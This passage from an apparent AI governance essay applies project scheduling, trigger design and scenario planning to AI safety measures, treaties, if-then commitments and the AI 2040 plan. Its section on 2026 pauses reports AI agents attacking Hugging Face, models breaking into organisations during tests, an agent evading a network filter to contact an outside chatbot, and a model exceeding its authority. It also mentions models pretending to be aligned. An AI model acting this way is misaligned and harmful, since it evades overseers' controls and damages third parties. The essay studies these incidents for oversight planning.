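2. Draw an arrow to each step from every step that has to finish before it can start.
3. Estimate how long each step takes.
4. Work forward from today. A step's earliest finish is its own duration plus the latest of the earliest finishes among the steps it waits for.
5. Work backward from the end to find the latest date at which each step can finish without delaying the whole.
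6. Look for arrows that somebody could remove.

A step's *slack* is how long people can delay it without delaying the whole plan, which equals its latest finish time minus its earliest. The *critical path* is the longest chain of dependent steps. Its steps have no slack, and its length determines the earliest date the plan can finish.

In the illustrative portfolio, the end point is the day the agreement with China takes effect. The five interventions break down into eight steps, with times given in years from now.

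| Step | Duration | Has to wait for | Earliest start and finish | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train auditors | 2 | nothing | 0 to 2 | 0 |
| Pass the audit law | 1 | nothing | 0 to 1 | 1 |
| Carry out the first audits | 1 | trained auditors and the law | 2 to 3 | 0 |
| Develop verification technology | 2 | nothing | 0 to 2 | 1 |
| Install it | 1 | the developed technology | 2 to 3 | 1 |
| Negotiate the agreement | 1 | findings from the audits | 3 to 4 | 0 |
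| Bring the agreement into force | 0.5 | the agreed text and installed verification | 4 to 4.5 | 0 |
| Foundational research | 5 | nothing | 0 to 5 | outside the chain |

The treaty enters into force after 4.5 years, at the end of a critical path that runs through auditor training, the first audits and the negotiations. If universities start the training programme six months late, the treaty will also be six months late, even though the programme looks like the most modest item in the portfolio and the treaty the hardest.

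Congress, by contrast, could spend two years on the law without delaying anything. The verification work also has a year of slack, but development and installation share it. If engineers take eight months too long on development, only four months remain for delays in installation.

Speeding up steps that have slack does not bring the agreement forward. For example, the White House accord already commits six companies to hire outside auditors, so the first audits might not need a law. But removing the arrow from the law to the audits saves no time, because the auditors would still be in training when the law passed. Shortening the training from two years to one would save a year, but shortening it to six months would save no more, because the law and the verification work would then set the date.

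The arrow from the audits to the negotiations is a more promising one to cut. A tool must exist before anyone can install it, but negotiators can start without the audit findings, which they wanted only as evidence that outside inspection is practical. If they start at once, the agreement can take effect after 3.5 years. The verification work is then on the critical path, and the talks can last up to three years without delaying the agreement, which is much more realistic than one year for a treaty between rivals. Cutting this arrow and shortening the training would each save a year, but doing both would save no more than one.

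Negotiating without evidence lowers the chance of an agreement. Suppose the talks succeed 60 per cent of the time with audit findings and 50 per cent without them, and that an agreement is useful only if it takes force before transformative AI arrives. If AI has not arrived by year 3.5, let q be the chance that it arrives within the following year. Waiting for the audits then works with probability 0.6 × (1 − q), against 0.5 for starting at once, so negotiators should wait if q is below one in six. Ord's forecast implies that q is about 6 per cent, if the probability is spread evenly between years three and five, so on his view they should wait. Someone who expects AI much sooner should favour starting at once. Negotiators could also draft most of the text now and leave the articles on inspection until the audits are done.

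### Measures that buy time

Foundational research isn't part of the chain that leads to the agreement, but its usefulness may depend on the agreement. Suppose that transformative AI would arrive after 4.75 years if nobody slowed it. The research takes five years, so it would finish three months too late. But the agreement takes effect after 4.5 years, and if it delays AI by even one year, the research will finish in time.

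With the agreement in force after 4.5 years, this works only if AI would otherwise have arrived between then and year five. Before that, the agreement would be too late, and after it, the research would be in time without an agreement. If negotiators do not wait for the audits, the period starts at year 3.5 instead, provided that the agreement then delays AI by at least a year and a half. On Ord's forecast, again spread evenly, this raises the chance that AI would arrive in that period from 2.5 to 7.5 per cent. The gain is small because Ord gives AI an 80 per cent chance of taking more than five years.

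The three-month margin is also smaller than it looks, because by then a developer may already be training the system in question, and a limit on training does nothing about a finished model. An agreement meant to protect slower work has to take effect well before the danger, so finishing it a year early is worth more than it appears from the schedule alone.

Two published proposals aim mainly to gain time. The AI Futures Project wants to delay superintelligence until 2040 so that the world is ready for it, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes halting dangerous advances until development can continue without catastrophic risks, while people keep using today's safe applications. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues wrote it at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that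 has long warned about superintelligence.

If a treaty sets a fixed date for ending a halt, researchers and their funders know how long they have, but the date may pass before the research is finished. Ending the halt only when a condition is met avoids this problem, but someone has to be able to judge when that happens, and governments may lose patience with a halt that has no visible end. Either way, the extra time is wasted if funders cut alignment research because the treaty has made the problem seem less urgent.

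### When the slow and expensive option comes first

*Marginal abatement cost curves and the optimal timing of mitigation measures* (Vogt-Schilb and Hallegatte, 2013) showed that cutting greenhouse gas emissions by starting with the cheapest option and working up to the most expensive can be a serious mistake when the options take different lengths of time to carry out. Governments often choose measures in this order.

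Their model has two options and an economy that emits 5 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. The *cheap* option costs $30 a tonne and can cut at most 1.5 billion tonnes a year, a level it takes 25 years to reach. The *deep* option costs $60 a tonne and can cut 3.5 billion tonnes a year, but takes 70 years to get there. In the car industry, the cheap option might be more efficient petrol engines, and the deep option might be a switch to electric cars.

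Suppose the government has to cut emissions by 75 per cent by 2050, which means removing 3.75 billion tonnes a year. The cheap option can supply 1.5 billion tonnes of this, so the deep, more expensive option has to supply the other 2.25 billion. The deep option grows by only 50 million tonnes each year, so it needs 45 years to reach that level. The least costly plan starts the deep option in 2006 and the cheap one in 2026, because the deep option is slow and the target can't be met without it.

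Vogt-Schilb and Hallegatte then added a 15 per cent cut as a target for 2020. A government that plans only for 2020 can meet it mostly with the cheap option, for $28 billion. One that also plans for 2050 spends $112 billion on the same cut, all of it on the deep option. The first government looks much more efficient in 2020, but if it turns to the deep option in 2021, that option can supply only 1.5 billion tonnes by 2050. Together with the cheap option's 1.5 billion, that makes 3 billion tonnes, which falls short of the 2050 target however much the government spends.

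The best order also depends on how the goal is defined. When Vogt-Schilb and Hallegatte limited total emissions between 2000 and 2050 instead of emissions in the final year, the cheap option came first again, because early cuts now counted. The deep option still had to start in 2023, four years before the cheap one reached its full size. The World Bank's *What you need to know about abatement costs and decarbonisation* (2023) calls the cheapest-first rule perfectly appropriate for a cut of about 10 per cent, but misleading for a country that wants to reach nearly zero.

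A later paper, *When starting with the most expensive option makes sense* (Vogt-Schilb, Meunier and Hallegatte, 2017), gives another reason to start early. Rushed work costs more because it needs more skilled people and equipment at once. In the paper's model, spending $25 to avoid a tonne of carbon in industry could be better than spending $15 to avoid a tonne in buildings, because industry was harder to clean up and needed a longer, smoother transition. The numerical example assumes that the cost of a year's work rises with the square of the amount done. If the cost of training auditors rose in the same way, training a hundred in one year would cost twice as much as training fifty a year for two years.

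Much of this applies to AI safety. A politician who wants to show progress within two years might pass the audit law first, because it is quick and visible, and leave the training programme for later. After two years she would have a law but no auditors. If the training started only then, the agreement in the worked schedule would take effect after 6.5 years instead of 4.5. It is better to order the steps by the latest date on which each can start. If AI is due in 4.75 years, the training has to begin within three months, while Congress can wait fifteen months to take up the law. The research should have begun three months ago, so either it has to go faster or something has to delay the AI.

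The difference between a deadline and a running total also applies to AI safety. Foundational research mainly has to be ready by a certain date, like the cut for 2050. Audits can prevent accidents from the first year, so delaying them does harm even if they would still be ready when transformative AI arrives. A planner who cares about both preventing early accidents and being ready for transformative AI has a reason to start quick and slow measures together.

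The result for climate policy does not cover measures that work only while people keep them up. Vogt-Schilb and colleagues give the example of driving less to cut emissions. Restricting who can use a model is another such measure, so a company can wait to adopt it until the model is dangerous. By contrast, auditors and tested verification tools remain useful for years after the money is spent.

Two other differences between the model and AI safety are larger. First, the government in the model knows its deadline, but nobody knows when transformative AI will arrive, and a slow project that would be ideal if it arrived in 2050 may be worthless if it arrives in 2029. Second, the deep option in the model does some good every year, because each electric car cuts emissions even if the programme is never completed, while half a theory of alignment may protect nobody. The case for starting early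 is therefore strongest for slow work with useful intermediate results, such as a course that produces a few auditors each year. Vogt-Schilb and Hallegatte also stress that the durations and costs in their 2013 model are only illustrative, so its principle applies to AI safety better than its numbers do.

In an article for VoxEU, a website on economic policy, they and Meunier advise governments to set the long-term objective first and work out what has to happen in each sector to meet it. Governments should then set short-term targets that keep each sector on course, and choose policies only after that. For AI safety, a good target for next year might be the number of auditors in training, even if no audits take place that year.

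### Limits of the method

A schedule depends on estimates of how long each step will take, and for research these estimates are poor. In 1958 the US Navy introduced a related technique, PERT, in which planners estimate the shortest plausible duration a, the most likely m and the longest b, and take (a + 4m + b)/6 as the expected duration. If foundational research could take 3 years, most likely takes 5 and might take 15, the expected duration is 6.3 years. Planners who use the most likely figure for every step will usually finish late.

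Steps that depend on several others are especially prone to delay. Suppose universities shorten auditor training to one year, so that the treaty text and the verification tools are both due after exactly three years. If each has an even chance of being on time, independently of the other, there is only a 25 per cent chance that both will be. Nobody should therefore promise the agreement for 3.5 years. The shorter schedule is still worth having, since a one-year delay would put the agreement back only to 4.5 years, the best date in the original plan.

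A builder who is behind schedule can hire more workers, but AI safety planners cannot use more funding to make the US Senate or the Chinese government decide faster. They can only prepare the steps they control, so that nothing is missing when those institutions are ready to act. The method also assumes that every step eventually succeeds, so planners also need to decide what to do if one fails.

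Publishing the plan also lets its opponents act before it takes effect. If governments announce that a limit on training will begin in 4.5 years, developers have a reason to finish their largest training runs before then, and each government has a reason to stockpile chips. If this brings transformative AI forward by six months, from 4.75 years to 4.25, it arrives before the limit begins, and the announcement has defeated the plan. Negotiators can reduce this danger by keeping the time between signature and entry into force short, or by freezing the largest training runs on the day they announce the talks. But a freeze would also need verification, and in this schedule the verification tools are not installed until year three.

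## Triggers and fallbacks

The critical path method produces a single schedule, but a plan can also branch. At certain points, the people carrying it out choose between prepared courses of action based on what has happened. A *trigger* is an observation that planners agree in advance will start a stated action. A *fallback* is the course to take if a step fails or its conditions do not hold. In the illustrative portfolio, the trigger might be that Washington and Beijing have no treaty text after four years, and the fallback might be for diplomats to pursue a smaller agreement among allied countries.

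Without a trigger, a fallback tends to come too late, because nobody wants to be the first to admit that the talks have failed. The action also has to be prepared before the trigger is met, or people will learn that they are in trouble without having a response ready.

### Scenario planning

Planners have to decide which futures to prepare for before they can write branches. *Scenario planning* means testing a strategy against several plausible futures instead of only the most likely one. Convergence Analysis recommends it for AI because forecasters have predicted AI poorly. One analysis found that predictions in a 2019 tournament on AI progress only narrowly beat chance, though an analysis of other AI questions found that forecasters did better. In a later tournament, specialists and forecasters with strong records debated the risk of extinction from AI for months without moving closer to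 agreement.

Planners build scenarios from *strategic parameters*, which are uncertain features of the world that affect which interventions will work. The economist Anton Korinek used three values for AI's arrival date: about five years, about twenty years, and business as usual. Anthropic used three for the difficulty of making AI safe, which it called optimistic, intermediate and pessimistic. Combining the two parameters gives nine scenarios. The combinations matter because someone might want AI to arrive later if alignment is hard, but sooner if it is easy.

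The number of combinations grows quickly as parameters are added. In a study of European competition law, Hua and Belfield chose parameters that gave 486 combinations, so they mostly assessed each parameter separately. Kilian and colleagues had fourteen parameters and more than fifteen million combinations. They surveyed experts and used a computer to group the answers into four scenarios, but this made the scenarios depend on expert forecasts, a dependence that scenario planning is supposed to reduce.

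For most plans, a small grid is probably enough to separate interventions that help in every future from those that help only in some. If the grid covers early or late arrival of advanced AI and good or bad relations with China, auditor training helps in all four cases, while the agreement is likely to succeed in only one. The grid does not show when to change course.

### Adaptive pathways and the Thames

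*Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues, 2013) presents a method for deciding when to change course and tries it on Dutch water management. Any measure may stop being good enough under some conditions, which are called its *adaptation tipping point*. The date on which those conditions arrive is its *sell-by date*, and it differs between scenarios. For example, engineers may know that a dike is high enough until the sea has risen by half a metre, but be much less sure whether that will take forty years or sixty.

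The method has eight steps:

1. Define success and list the main uncertainties.
2. Compare present and possible future conditions with that definition to find the gaps.
3. List actions that could close them.
4. Estimate each action's sell-by date in each scenario.
5. Join the actions into pathways, in which a new action takes over when the previous one reaches its tipping point.
6. Choose a few preferred pathways.
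7. Choose *signposts*, the information to track, and triggers, the values of a signpost at which a further action begins.
8. Write a plan that states what to do now and how to keep the later options open.

Haasnoot and colleagues draw the pathways like a metro map, with stations where planners can change lines. In their example, the current policy starts to miss its targets after four years. Actions A and D would then work for the rest of the century in every scenario. Action B would last only about five years, and action C would work for the rest of the century unless scenario X occurred. A government that cannot afford A or D could reasonably choose C, as long as someone watches for signs of X and the government can still switch.

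Some early choices rule out later options. As the sea rises, Dutch authorities could let the IJsselmeer, a large freshwater lake, rise with it, or use bigger pumps to hold the lake's level steady. If they chose the pumps, they could no longer raise the lake to store more fresh water.

London's flood plan is an example of this kind of planning. The Thames Barrier, which opened in 1984, protects the city from storm surges. Planners in the 2000s knew that they would eventually have to improve or replace it, but not when. An improved barrier could cope with about 2.3 metres of extra water, which was enough for the most probable estimates for 2100, but an early worst-case estimate was 4.2 metres.

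The plan they published in 2012 set out a series of possible pathways and a framework for switching between them, according to the Environment Agency's *Thames Estuary 2100* (2021). Work that made sense in every scenario, such as raising existing walls, came first. The pathways would not diverge until the water had risen by more than 50 centimetres, so the planners could put off the expensive choice between them for decades while they monitored ten indicators.

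They set each decision point by finding the water level at which a measure would become necessary and then allowing for its lead time:

trigger level = level at which the measure is needed − yearly rise × lead time

Suppose London needs a new barrier once the water has risen 70 centimetres, and the water rises one centimetre a year (these figures are invented). Work must start at 50 centimetres if planning and building take twenty years, and at 40 if they take thirty.

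The real plan has since changed in much this way. In the plan's first full review, described in the Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023*, the agency moved the deadline for choosing the barrier's future from 2050 to 2040 to allow enough time for planning and approval before construction. The chosen option still has to be working by 2070, so the interval between decision and operation grew from twenty years to thirty. The agency also brought forward the deadline for upgrading defences upstream of the barrier from 2065 to 2050.

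The Thames was an easy case because London already had very good protection, the danger had one main cause, and cheap work on the walls gave planners more time. According to the Environment Agency's *Taking an adaptive approach*, staff review the indicators every five years and update the plan every ten. AI can change too much in five years for that timetable to work.

### Four futures and an off switch

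*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, by Barnett and Scher (2025) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, applies scenario thinking to AI. It describes four ways governments might respond to advanced AI, along with about 400 research questions. The danger ratings in the table come from this paper.

| Future | What it requires | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Harmful lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
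| Off Switch and Halt | Governments that can monitor and stop dangerous AI work worldwide, and that agree to do so | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US National Project | A lasting American lead, tight security, aligned AI, and no war or seizure of power at home | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | Companies that can protect their models, and defences that keep up with attackers | High | High | Medium | Medium |
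| Threat of Sabotage | Rivals that can see each other's progress and disrupt it in time | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

"Lock-in" means the world gets stuck with something harmful, such as a permanent global dictatorship. The Light-Touch future resembles the present, but Barnett and Scher have seen no credible account of how it could last. They expect governments to step in once AI matters to national security. Sabotage requires an awkward level of security at AI projects, strong enough to keep out terrorists but weak enough to let in rival governments. The threat of sabotage would no longer work if one country could finish faster than the other could notice and respond.

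Barnett and Scher want a worldwide halt to the most advanced AI development, possibly for decades, until researchers can justify confidence in continuing. They accept that there is too little political will for a halt now, so they mainly ask governments to build an *Off Switch*, the technical, legal and institutional means to halt dangerous AI work if they later decide to. People who doubt that AI will escape control could still support it, since its monitoring would help against terrorists and the spread of dangerous models. It would also be useful from several starting points. For example, a US National Project could turn to a halt if it found its own work too dangerous.

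There is a good argument for preparing a fallback before anyone agrees that it is necessary. If the means to halt AI development take three years to build and governments become alarmed two years before a disaster, they can halt it in time only if someone has already done at least a year of the work. The same reasoning supports funding verification technology early, because an Off Switch would need it.

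The Halt's low danger ratings are less persuasive because they apply to a halt that works. Barnett and Scher list its difficulty as a drawback but do not count it in the ratings. If an attempted halt had a 30 per cent chance of working and otherwise left the world in a secret race, its overall danger might not be low. They also admit that an Off Switch could be abused for authoritarian ends, is not a complete strategy, and has no close historical parallel. The world has banned biological weapons and phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, but AI is likely to be far more useful than either just before people would have to stop developing it.

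An Off Switch also needs a trigger. Barnett and Scher suggest levels of response for different dangers, from shutting down one rogue system to a long moratorium, but treat its detailed design as an open question.

### If-then commitments

Some AI companies have tried to write triggers for themselves. In an *if-then commitment*, a developer promises to have specified safeguards in place if a model has a specified dangerous capability, and to delay release or further development if those safeguards are not ready. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, explains it in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024).

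His main example concerns chemical and biological weapons. The *tripwire* capability is advising someone without relevant expertise well enough to give them a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon. He imagines a person with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and gives more than 10 per cent as an example of a substantial chance. Once a model can do this, the developer must ensure that even determined users can't get such advice from it and that terrorists are highly unlikely to steal its weights. A developer that can't do both should not release the model or even store it.

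People who disagree about the future can accept the same commitment. Someone who expects the tripwire to be crossed next year expects strong safeguards soon, while someone who thinks it never will be expects the company to do little more than run tests.

The commitment protects people only if the developer measures the capability in time, the safeguards are ready, and the developer still complies when compliance is expensive. Suppose the chances are 80, 70 and 90 per cent, each given that the earlier conditions are met. The commitment then works about 50 per cent of the time. If competition cuts the chance of compliance to 30 per cent, the commitment works only about 17 per cent of the time, even if the tests are just as good.

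Measurement is difficult because the most informative test would be to ask novices to build a weapon. Evaluators can have people attempt similar laboratory work with a harmless substitute, but this is slow and expensive, so most ask the model questions that are easier than the real task. A poor score is reassuring, but a good one does not prove that the model could guide someone through the whole process. A model may also do better with different prompts, further training or additional tools, or do well only because it has memorised similar questions. Karnofsky therefore recommends a buffer, with safeguards due once tests suggest that the tripwire is near.

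Companies can also move a tripwire that they never wrote down. The forum post *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* suggests that people writing commitments in 2020 would have called for a pause if AI behaved deceptively or pretended to be aligned, and argues that models have now done these things or come close. Anyone choosing tripwires in hindsight can pick ones that models have already crossed, and researchers may have learned since 2020 that some early warning signs matter less than they seemed to. But the post shows why people should write down their tripwires before they get used to the behaviour.

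Karnofsky thinks such commitments suit only some dangers. They work best where a developer can prevent a few large disasters and are least useful where harm builds up through many small incidents.

### How early a trigger must come

The buffer can be calculated if a capability grows at a steady rate. Let D be the dangerous level, L the time the response takes, and d the time in which the capability doubles. The response finishes in time only if it starts at or below

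T = D / 2^(L/d)

If the length of task that AI can handle doubles every four months and the response takes twelve months, that length will double three times before the response is ready. The trigger must therefore be set at one eighth of the dangerous level. Planners have to halve the trigger level for each doubling expected during the lead time, whereas planners on the Thames subtract a fixed amount for each year.

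Suppose AI becomes dangerous when it can do tasks that take a skilled person 160 hours, about a month of full-time work. The latest safe triggers would be as follows.

| Time the response takes | Doubling every 3 months | Every 4 months | Every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 80 hours | 95 hours | 119 hours |
| 12 months | 10 hours | 20 hours | 49 hours |
| 24 months | 38 minutes | 2.5 hours | 15 hours |

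All three doubling times have some support. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) estimated 89 days for the period since 2024, the UK AI Security Institute later estimated a little over four months, and the trend from 2019 to 2025 was about seven months. A company that can tighten access to a model in three months can wait until AI's time horizon is at least half the dangerous length. Legislators who need two years would have to start when AI can do only a few hours' work, long before most voters would see a reason to act.

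Response time includes delays in testing. If a developer tests its models every four months, a model may pass the trigger just after one test and go unnoticed until the next. With a four-month doubling time, this delay means the trigger would have to be set at one sixteenth of the dangerous level instead of one eighth.

METR estimates the length of tasks that a model can complete with 50% success, measured by how long they take a skilled human. In May 2026, in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more and warned that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. It therefore could not reliably tell whether a model had reached a trigger set at 20 hours. If a response takes twelve months and the task length doubles every four months, the right trigger for a danger at 128 hours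 is 16 hours. METR evaluated the model in March 2026, so if the trend continued, AI would reach 128 hours by about March 2027.

Evaluators can write longer tasks, but measuring how long skilled people need to complete them takes time. Meanwhile, a developer could adopt a rule of treating a model as above the trigger unless its tests show that the model is below it. This rule would sometimes impose safeguards too early, but it would also give developers a reason to pay for better tests.

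The formula is reliable only if its assumptions hold. A sudden jump in capability could use up the whole buffer at once. Task length is also only a rough guide to danger, since a model that can complete week-long software tasks may still be unable to guide someone through laboratory work.

### Whether companies complied in 2026

Anthropic's original policy contained a promise of this kind. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company would pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, removed that promise. Firstpost reported that the company blamed stronger competition and a lack of effective regulation. The new policy relies on a safety roadmap and risk reports, with provisions for outside review,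 and has an appendix on commitments related to competitors. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

OpenAI provides the clearest example of a trigger that led to action. On 7 August 2026, the company said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity in its safety framework. Reuters reported that OpenAI paused internal work on the model wherever that work did not meet stronger controls. OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating in *Path to Astra* on 1 September and began to release the model two days later. The public version refuses advanced requests about cyberattacks, and only a small group of testers can use the model's full cyber abilities.

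The trigger led to tighter controls but did not prevent the release. That can be consistent with an if-then commitment, which calls for a halt only if the safeguards are not ready. In the early version of OpenAI's framework that Karnofsky described, the company scored models after applying safeguards and could release only those that scored medium or below. The safety of a release under such a rule depends on how well the safeguards work, and a company that judges its own safeguards has a reason to rate them generously. Models also moved from one level to the next quickly. OpenAI had first treated a model as High for cybersecurity, the level below Critical, only in February, so work on a safeguard that took a year to build would have had to begin before then.

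Most of the other halts in 2026 followed incidents. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI put a two-week pause on some of the training that prepares its latest models for release. Anthropic's models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests, and the company reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. On 20 September, an OpenAI agent in training got past a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot. The company stopped that run and announced a much wider pause for its most capable models.

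| Action in 2026 | What came before it | Did a prior trigger require it? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI tightens controls on Astra | A possible, then confirmed, Critical rating | Largely yes |
| OpenAI pauses some training for two weeks | The attack on Hugging Face | Apparently improvised |
| OpenAI delays its largest planned training run until 28 August | The attack and the possible Critical rating | Unclear |
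| Anthropic pauses evaluations and some training | Break-ins during its own tests | Apparently improvised |
| OpenAI widens its pause in September | An agent that evaded a network filter | Apparently improvised |
| OpenAI shelves the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Internal tests in which the model exceeded its authority | Unclear |

The improvised pauses count in the companies' favour, because they show that developers will sometimes make real sacrifices without a rule requiring it. But an incident is a poor trigger, since the harm has already begun. Both the attack on Hugging Face and Anthropic's break-ins happened during cybersecurity evaluations, so tests meant to warn of danger also caused some of it.

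An improvised pause also doesn't specify when it should end. OpenAI said it would resume training when it was confident it had added enough safeguards, a condition outsiders cannot check. The minimum standards due under the White House accord would be a sensible place to state what must stop training and what would allow it to restart.

### Flexible and firm commitments

Anthropic has argued that governance of such a fast-moving technology should be iterative. This is reasonable, since companies only began publishing these policies in 2023, and Karnofsky warned that many of the tests and safeguards in use could look ill-conceived within a year or two. A company that could never amend its policy might have to keep a useless test or ignore a new danger. The Environment Agency also revised its flood plan as it learned more.

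GovAI describes Anthropic's case for dropping the pause as a collective action problem, in which the danger depends on what all frontier developers do and a company that slows down will fall behind. Gan's model supports the first point, since a common rule reduced risk far more than one developer's restraint. A careful company that gives up its lead may also lose influence over the others.

The main argument for firm commitments is that they matter most when they are inconvenient. A company is most likely to reach a dangerous capability when competition is fierce, which is also when it will most want to amend its promise. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz reports that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments, and that some now consider all such promises worthless. Other developers might hold back if they trusted Anthropic to do the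 same, but they have less reason to trust a promise it can withdraw.

Competition was also foreseeable, and in 2024 Karnofsky suggested that voluntary commitments could include an escape clause letting a company stop complying if a developer without similar safeguards is close to building a more capable model. Outsiders can ask whether the condition in such a clause has been met, whereas a company can amend its commitments simply by deciding to. Karnofsky never expected voluntary commitments to be enough in the long run, and thought they would need outside auditors and eventually regulation.

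The best compromise is to make some changes to a commitment easier than others. A company should be free to replace a bad test or tighten a safeguard at once. Before it weakens a safeguard or removes a pause, it should give enough notice for others to respond, and an outside auditor should confirm that any escape condition holds. The London revision fits this pattern because it moved important deadlines earlier but still left years to prepare. Anthropic issued four further versions of its policy between April and July 2026, which leaves little time for anyone who relies on a particular version to adjust.

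### Triggers for the illustrative portfolio

The schedule for the illustrative portfolio can have branches of its own. The dates below count from its start.

| Intervention | Trigger | Fallback |
|---|---|---|
| Auditor training | After 18 months, the course is on track to produce less than half the auditors needed | Auditors examine only the largest developers at first |
| Audit law | After 18 months, neither house of Congress has passed a bill | States require audits, or companies accept them by contract |
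| Verification technology | After 30 months, the tools cannot detect hidden training | The agreement covers only declared data centres, where inspectors can count chips |
| Agreement with China | After four years, there is no agreed text | Allied countries limit training among themselves |
| Foundational research | AI reaches one eighth of the task length needed for independent research | Researchers write up their open problems for AI to work on |

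Each fallback has a lead time too. In the original schedule, Congress could take two years to pass the law without delaying the first audits. But if companies would need six months to agree to audits by contract, planners have to start on the contracts after 18 months, while the bill might still pass. They can pursue both for the last six months, provided legislators do not treat the contracts as a reason to drop the bill.

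A fallback should also depend on different people from the step it replaces. Audits by contract need the companies' consent, so they would protect the plan if Congress were divided, but not if the companies had decided to resist audits. State laws would cover that case unless Congress had already overridden them. *AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project's roadmap, also has decision points, and each raises the question of whether the people needed to carry out the other branch could still act.

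## Published plans examined

Few people who recommend AI safety interventions have published a plan detailed enough to check its parts against each other. The most detailed plan appeared in July 2026, and the same group drafted a rougher one in case governments do not cooperate. Dario Amodei's proposal of September 2026 is much shorter. A checklist from 2024 is also useful because two years of events have tested it.

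### The steps of Plan A

The AI Futures Project spent a year on *AI 2040: Plan A*. Its announcement, *AI 2040*, calls the plan a recommendation rather than a prediction. The scenario describes, year by year, what might happen if the American government made only good choices while every other government pursued its own interests. In the scenario, superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of it, explains in *Introducing Plan A* that the plan is meant as a minimum standard, so politicians who propose something else should be able to show that their own policy ends at least as well.

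The plan has five main steps:

1. **Declare computing capacity.** The United States and China take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, tell each other where their existing chips are, and move them into data centres that the other side can inspect.
2. **Halt training temporarily.** Companies may keep running finished models, but nobody trains new ones.
3. **Negotiate.** The two governments, and later others, work out how training can resume.
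4. **Resume training in the open.** Under *total research transparency*, companies publish their training code and methods but keep the weights secret.
5. **Advance slowly.** Both countries raise a shared ceiling on capability at the same rate. In the mid-2030s they stop at AI about as able as the best human experts and use it to work on alignment, until they trust AI enough to give it some authority around 2040.

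Locating the AI chips first makes the halt credible, since neither government would stop training without knowing where the other's chips were. New chips are easy to track because few companies design them and few factories make them. Most existing chips are in huge data centres, and inspectors can trace the rest through sales records. The project estimates that inspectors could find 98.5 per cent of existing chips. The halt then gives diplomats time to negotiate, because neither side pulls ahead during the talks. After training resumes, the published research lets each government see what the other's companies are doing and object before a dangerous method spreads.

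This order is mostly sound, but the beginning is fragile. Alexander writes that the technology to monitor data centres would take one or two years to prepare. If Lifland and his colleagues are right about a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, governments might have to sign before the technology is ready. The scenario allows for this with what *Total research transparency would be nice* calls a crude stopgap deal, rushed at first and strengthened later. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a review, points out that AI will help little with enforcement at the start and much more afterwards. Cheating would therefore be easiest in the first years, before either government had seen much benefit from the agreement.

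### What the authors think could go wrong

The authors consider several ways Plan A could fail. The governments might never sign the treaty, verification might prove harder than expected, or China might run a secret project. AI might manipulate people on a large scale, or the treaty might collapse before anyone has solved alignment. The authors worry most that a harmful AI design could get past all the safeguards. They respond to several of these concerns by arguing that the present race is worse. That is a reason to prefer Plan A to the race, but it does not show that Plan A is better than another plan.

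*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by a co-author of the plan, reports a colleague's estimate that the deal has about a 50 per cent chance of breaking down or seriously degrading within ten years. The co-author sees a risk of around 20 per cent that a secret project overtakes the deal or comes close enough to force the others to respond.

In the scenario, a secret project would need more than ten years to reach superintelligence, although the world had stopped only about a year short of it. The best explanation is that the project would have very few chips. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times as much computing power makes this kind of progress about five times as fast. By the same rule, a project with the missing 1.5 per cent of chips would need roughly 19 years to do a year's work. Nobody knows whether the rule holds for such small projects, and methods that others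 published would shorten the wait.

Open research therefore helps cheats as well as inspectors. The same author compared three degrees of openness.

| Arrangement | Share of AI progress that leaks to secret projects | Share of safety-relevant information that reaches the wider world |
|---|---|---|
| Companies publish all methods | 38% | 90% |
| Isolated auditors see the methods and pass on agreed findings | 24% | 40% |
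| Isolated auditors report almost nothing | 7% | 0% |

The estimates are one supporter's guesses, and the original table contains an error. It lists 67 per cent as the share of progress in methods that full publication would protect, but the total of 38 per cent is correct only if 67 per cent is the share that leaks. Even so, the middle row is attractive to anyone who fears secret projects more than careless regulators. Plan A is only partly consistent here, because the openness that makes the deal trustworthy also makes missing a hidden data centre more dangerous.

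### The case against a complete halt

The authors call a complete halt *Plan S*. They are sympathetic to it but expect that even a well-run halt would plausibly collapse within about a decade. Alexander cites the nuclear treaties between Russia and the United States, which lasted a few decades until the last one expired in 2026, and the nuclear deal with Iran, which lasted barely two years. If a halt collapses after ten years in which nobody learned much about advanced AI, the race resumes where it stopped, perhaps between governments that trust each other less. Chips and methods also improve over time, until a cluster small enough to hide could train a dangerous system.

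*Five counterintuitive insights* adds that how people use a slowdown matters more than how long it lasts. Safety researchers who had spent years on the systems that preceded today's language models might have had to throw most of their work away. If AI advances carefully during a slowdown, researchers can study the relevant systems and use AI to help. Companies can also use safer methods that need more computing power, because their competitors have to do the same. The author estimates a 95 per cent chance of a great future if the world carries out Plan A well for ten years, 50 per cent with ten years of crude limits on computing power, and 20 per cent with no slowdown.

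If a deal has a 50 per cent risk of collapse over ten years, and the risk is steady, its yearly risk is 6.7 per cent. Suppose researchers need ten years to solve alignment with the help of advanced AI and thirty without it. A thirty-year halt with the same yearly risk would have only a 12.5 per cent chance of lasting. To match the ten-year deal's 50 per cent chance, the halt would need a yearly risk of about 2.3 per cent.

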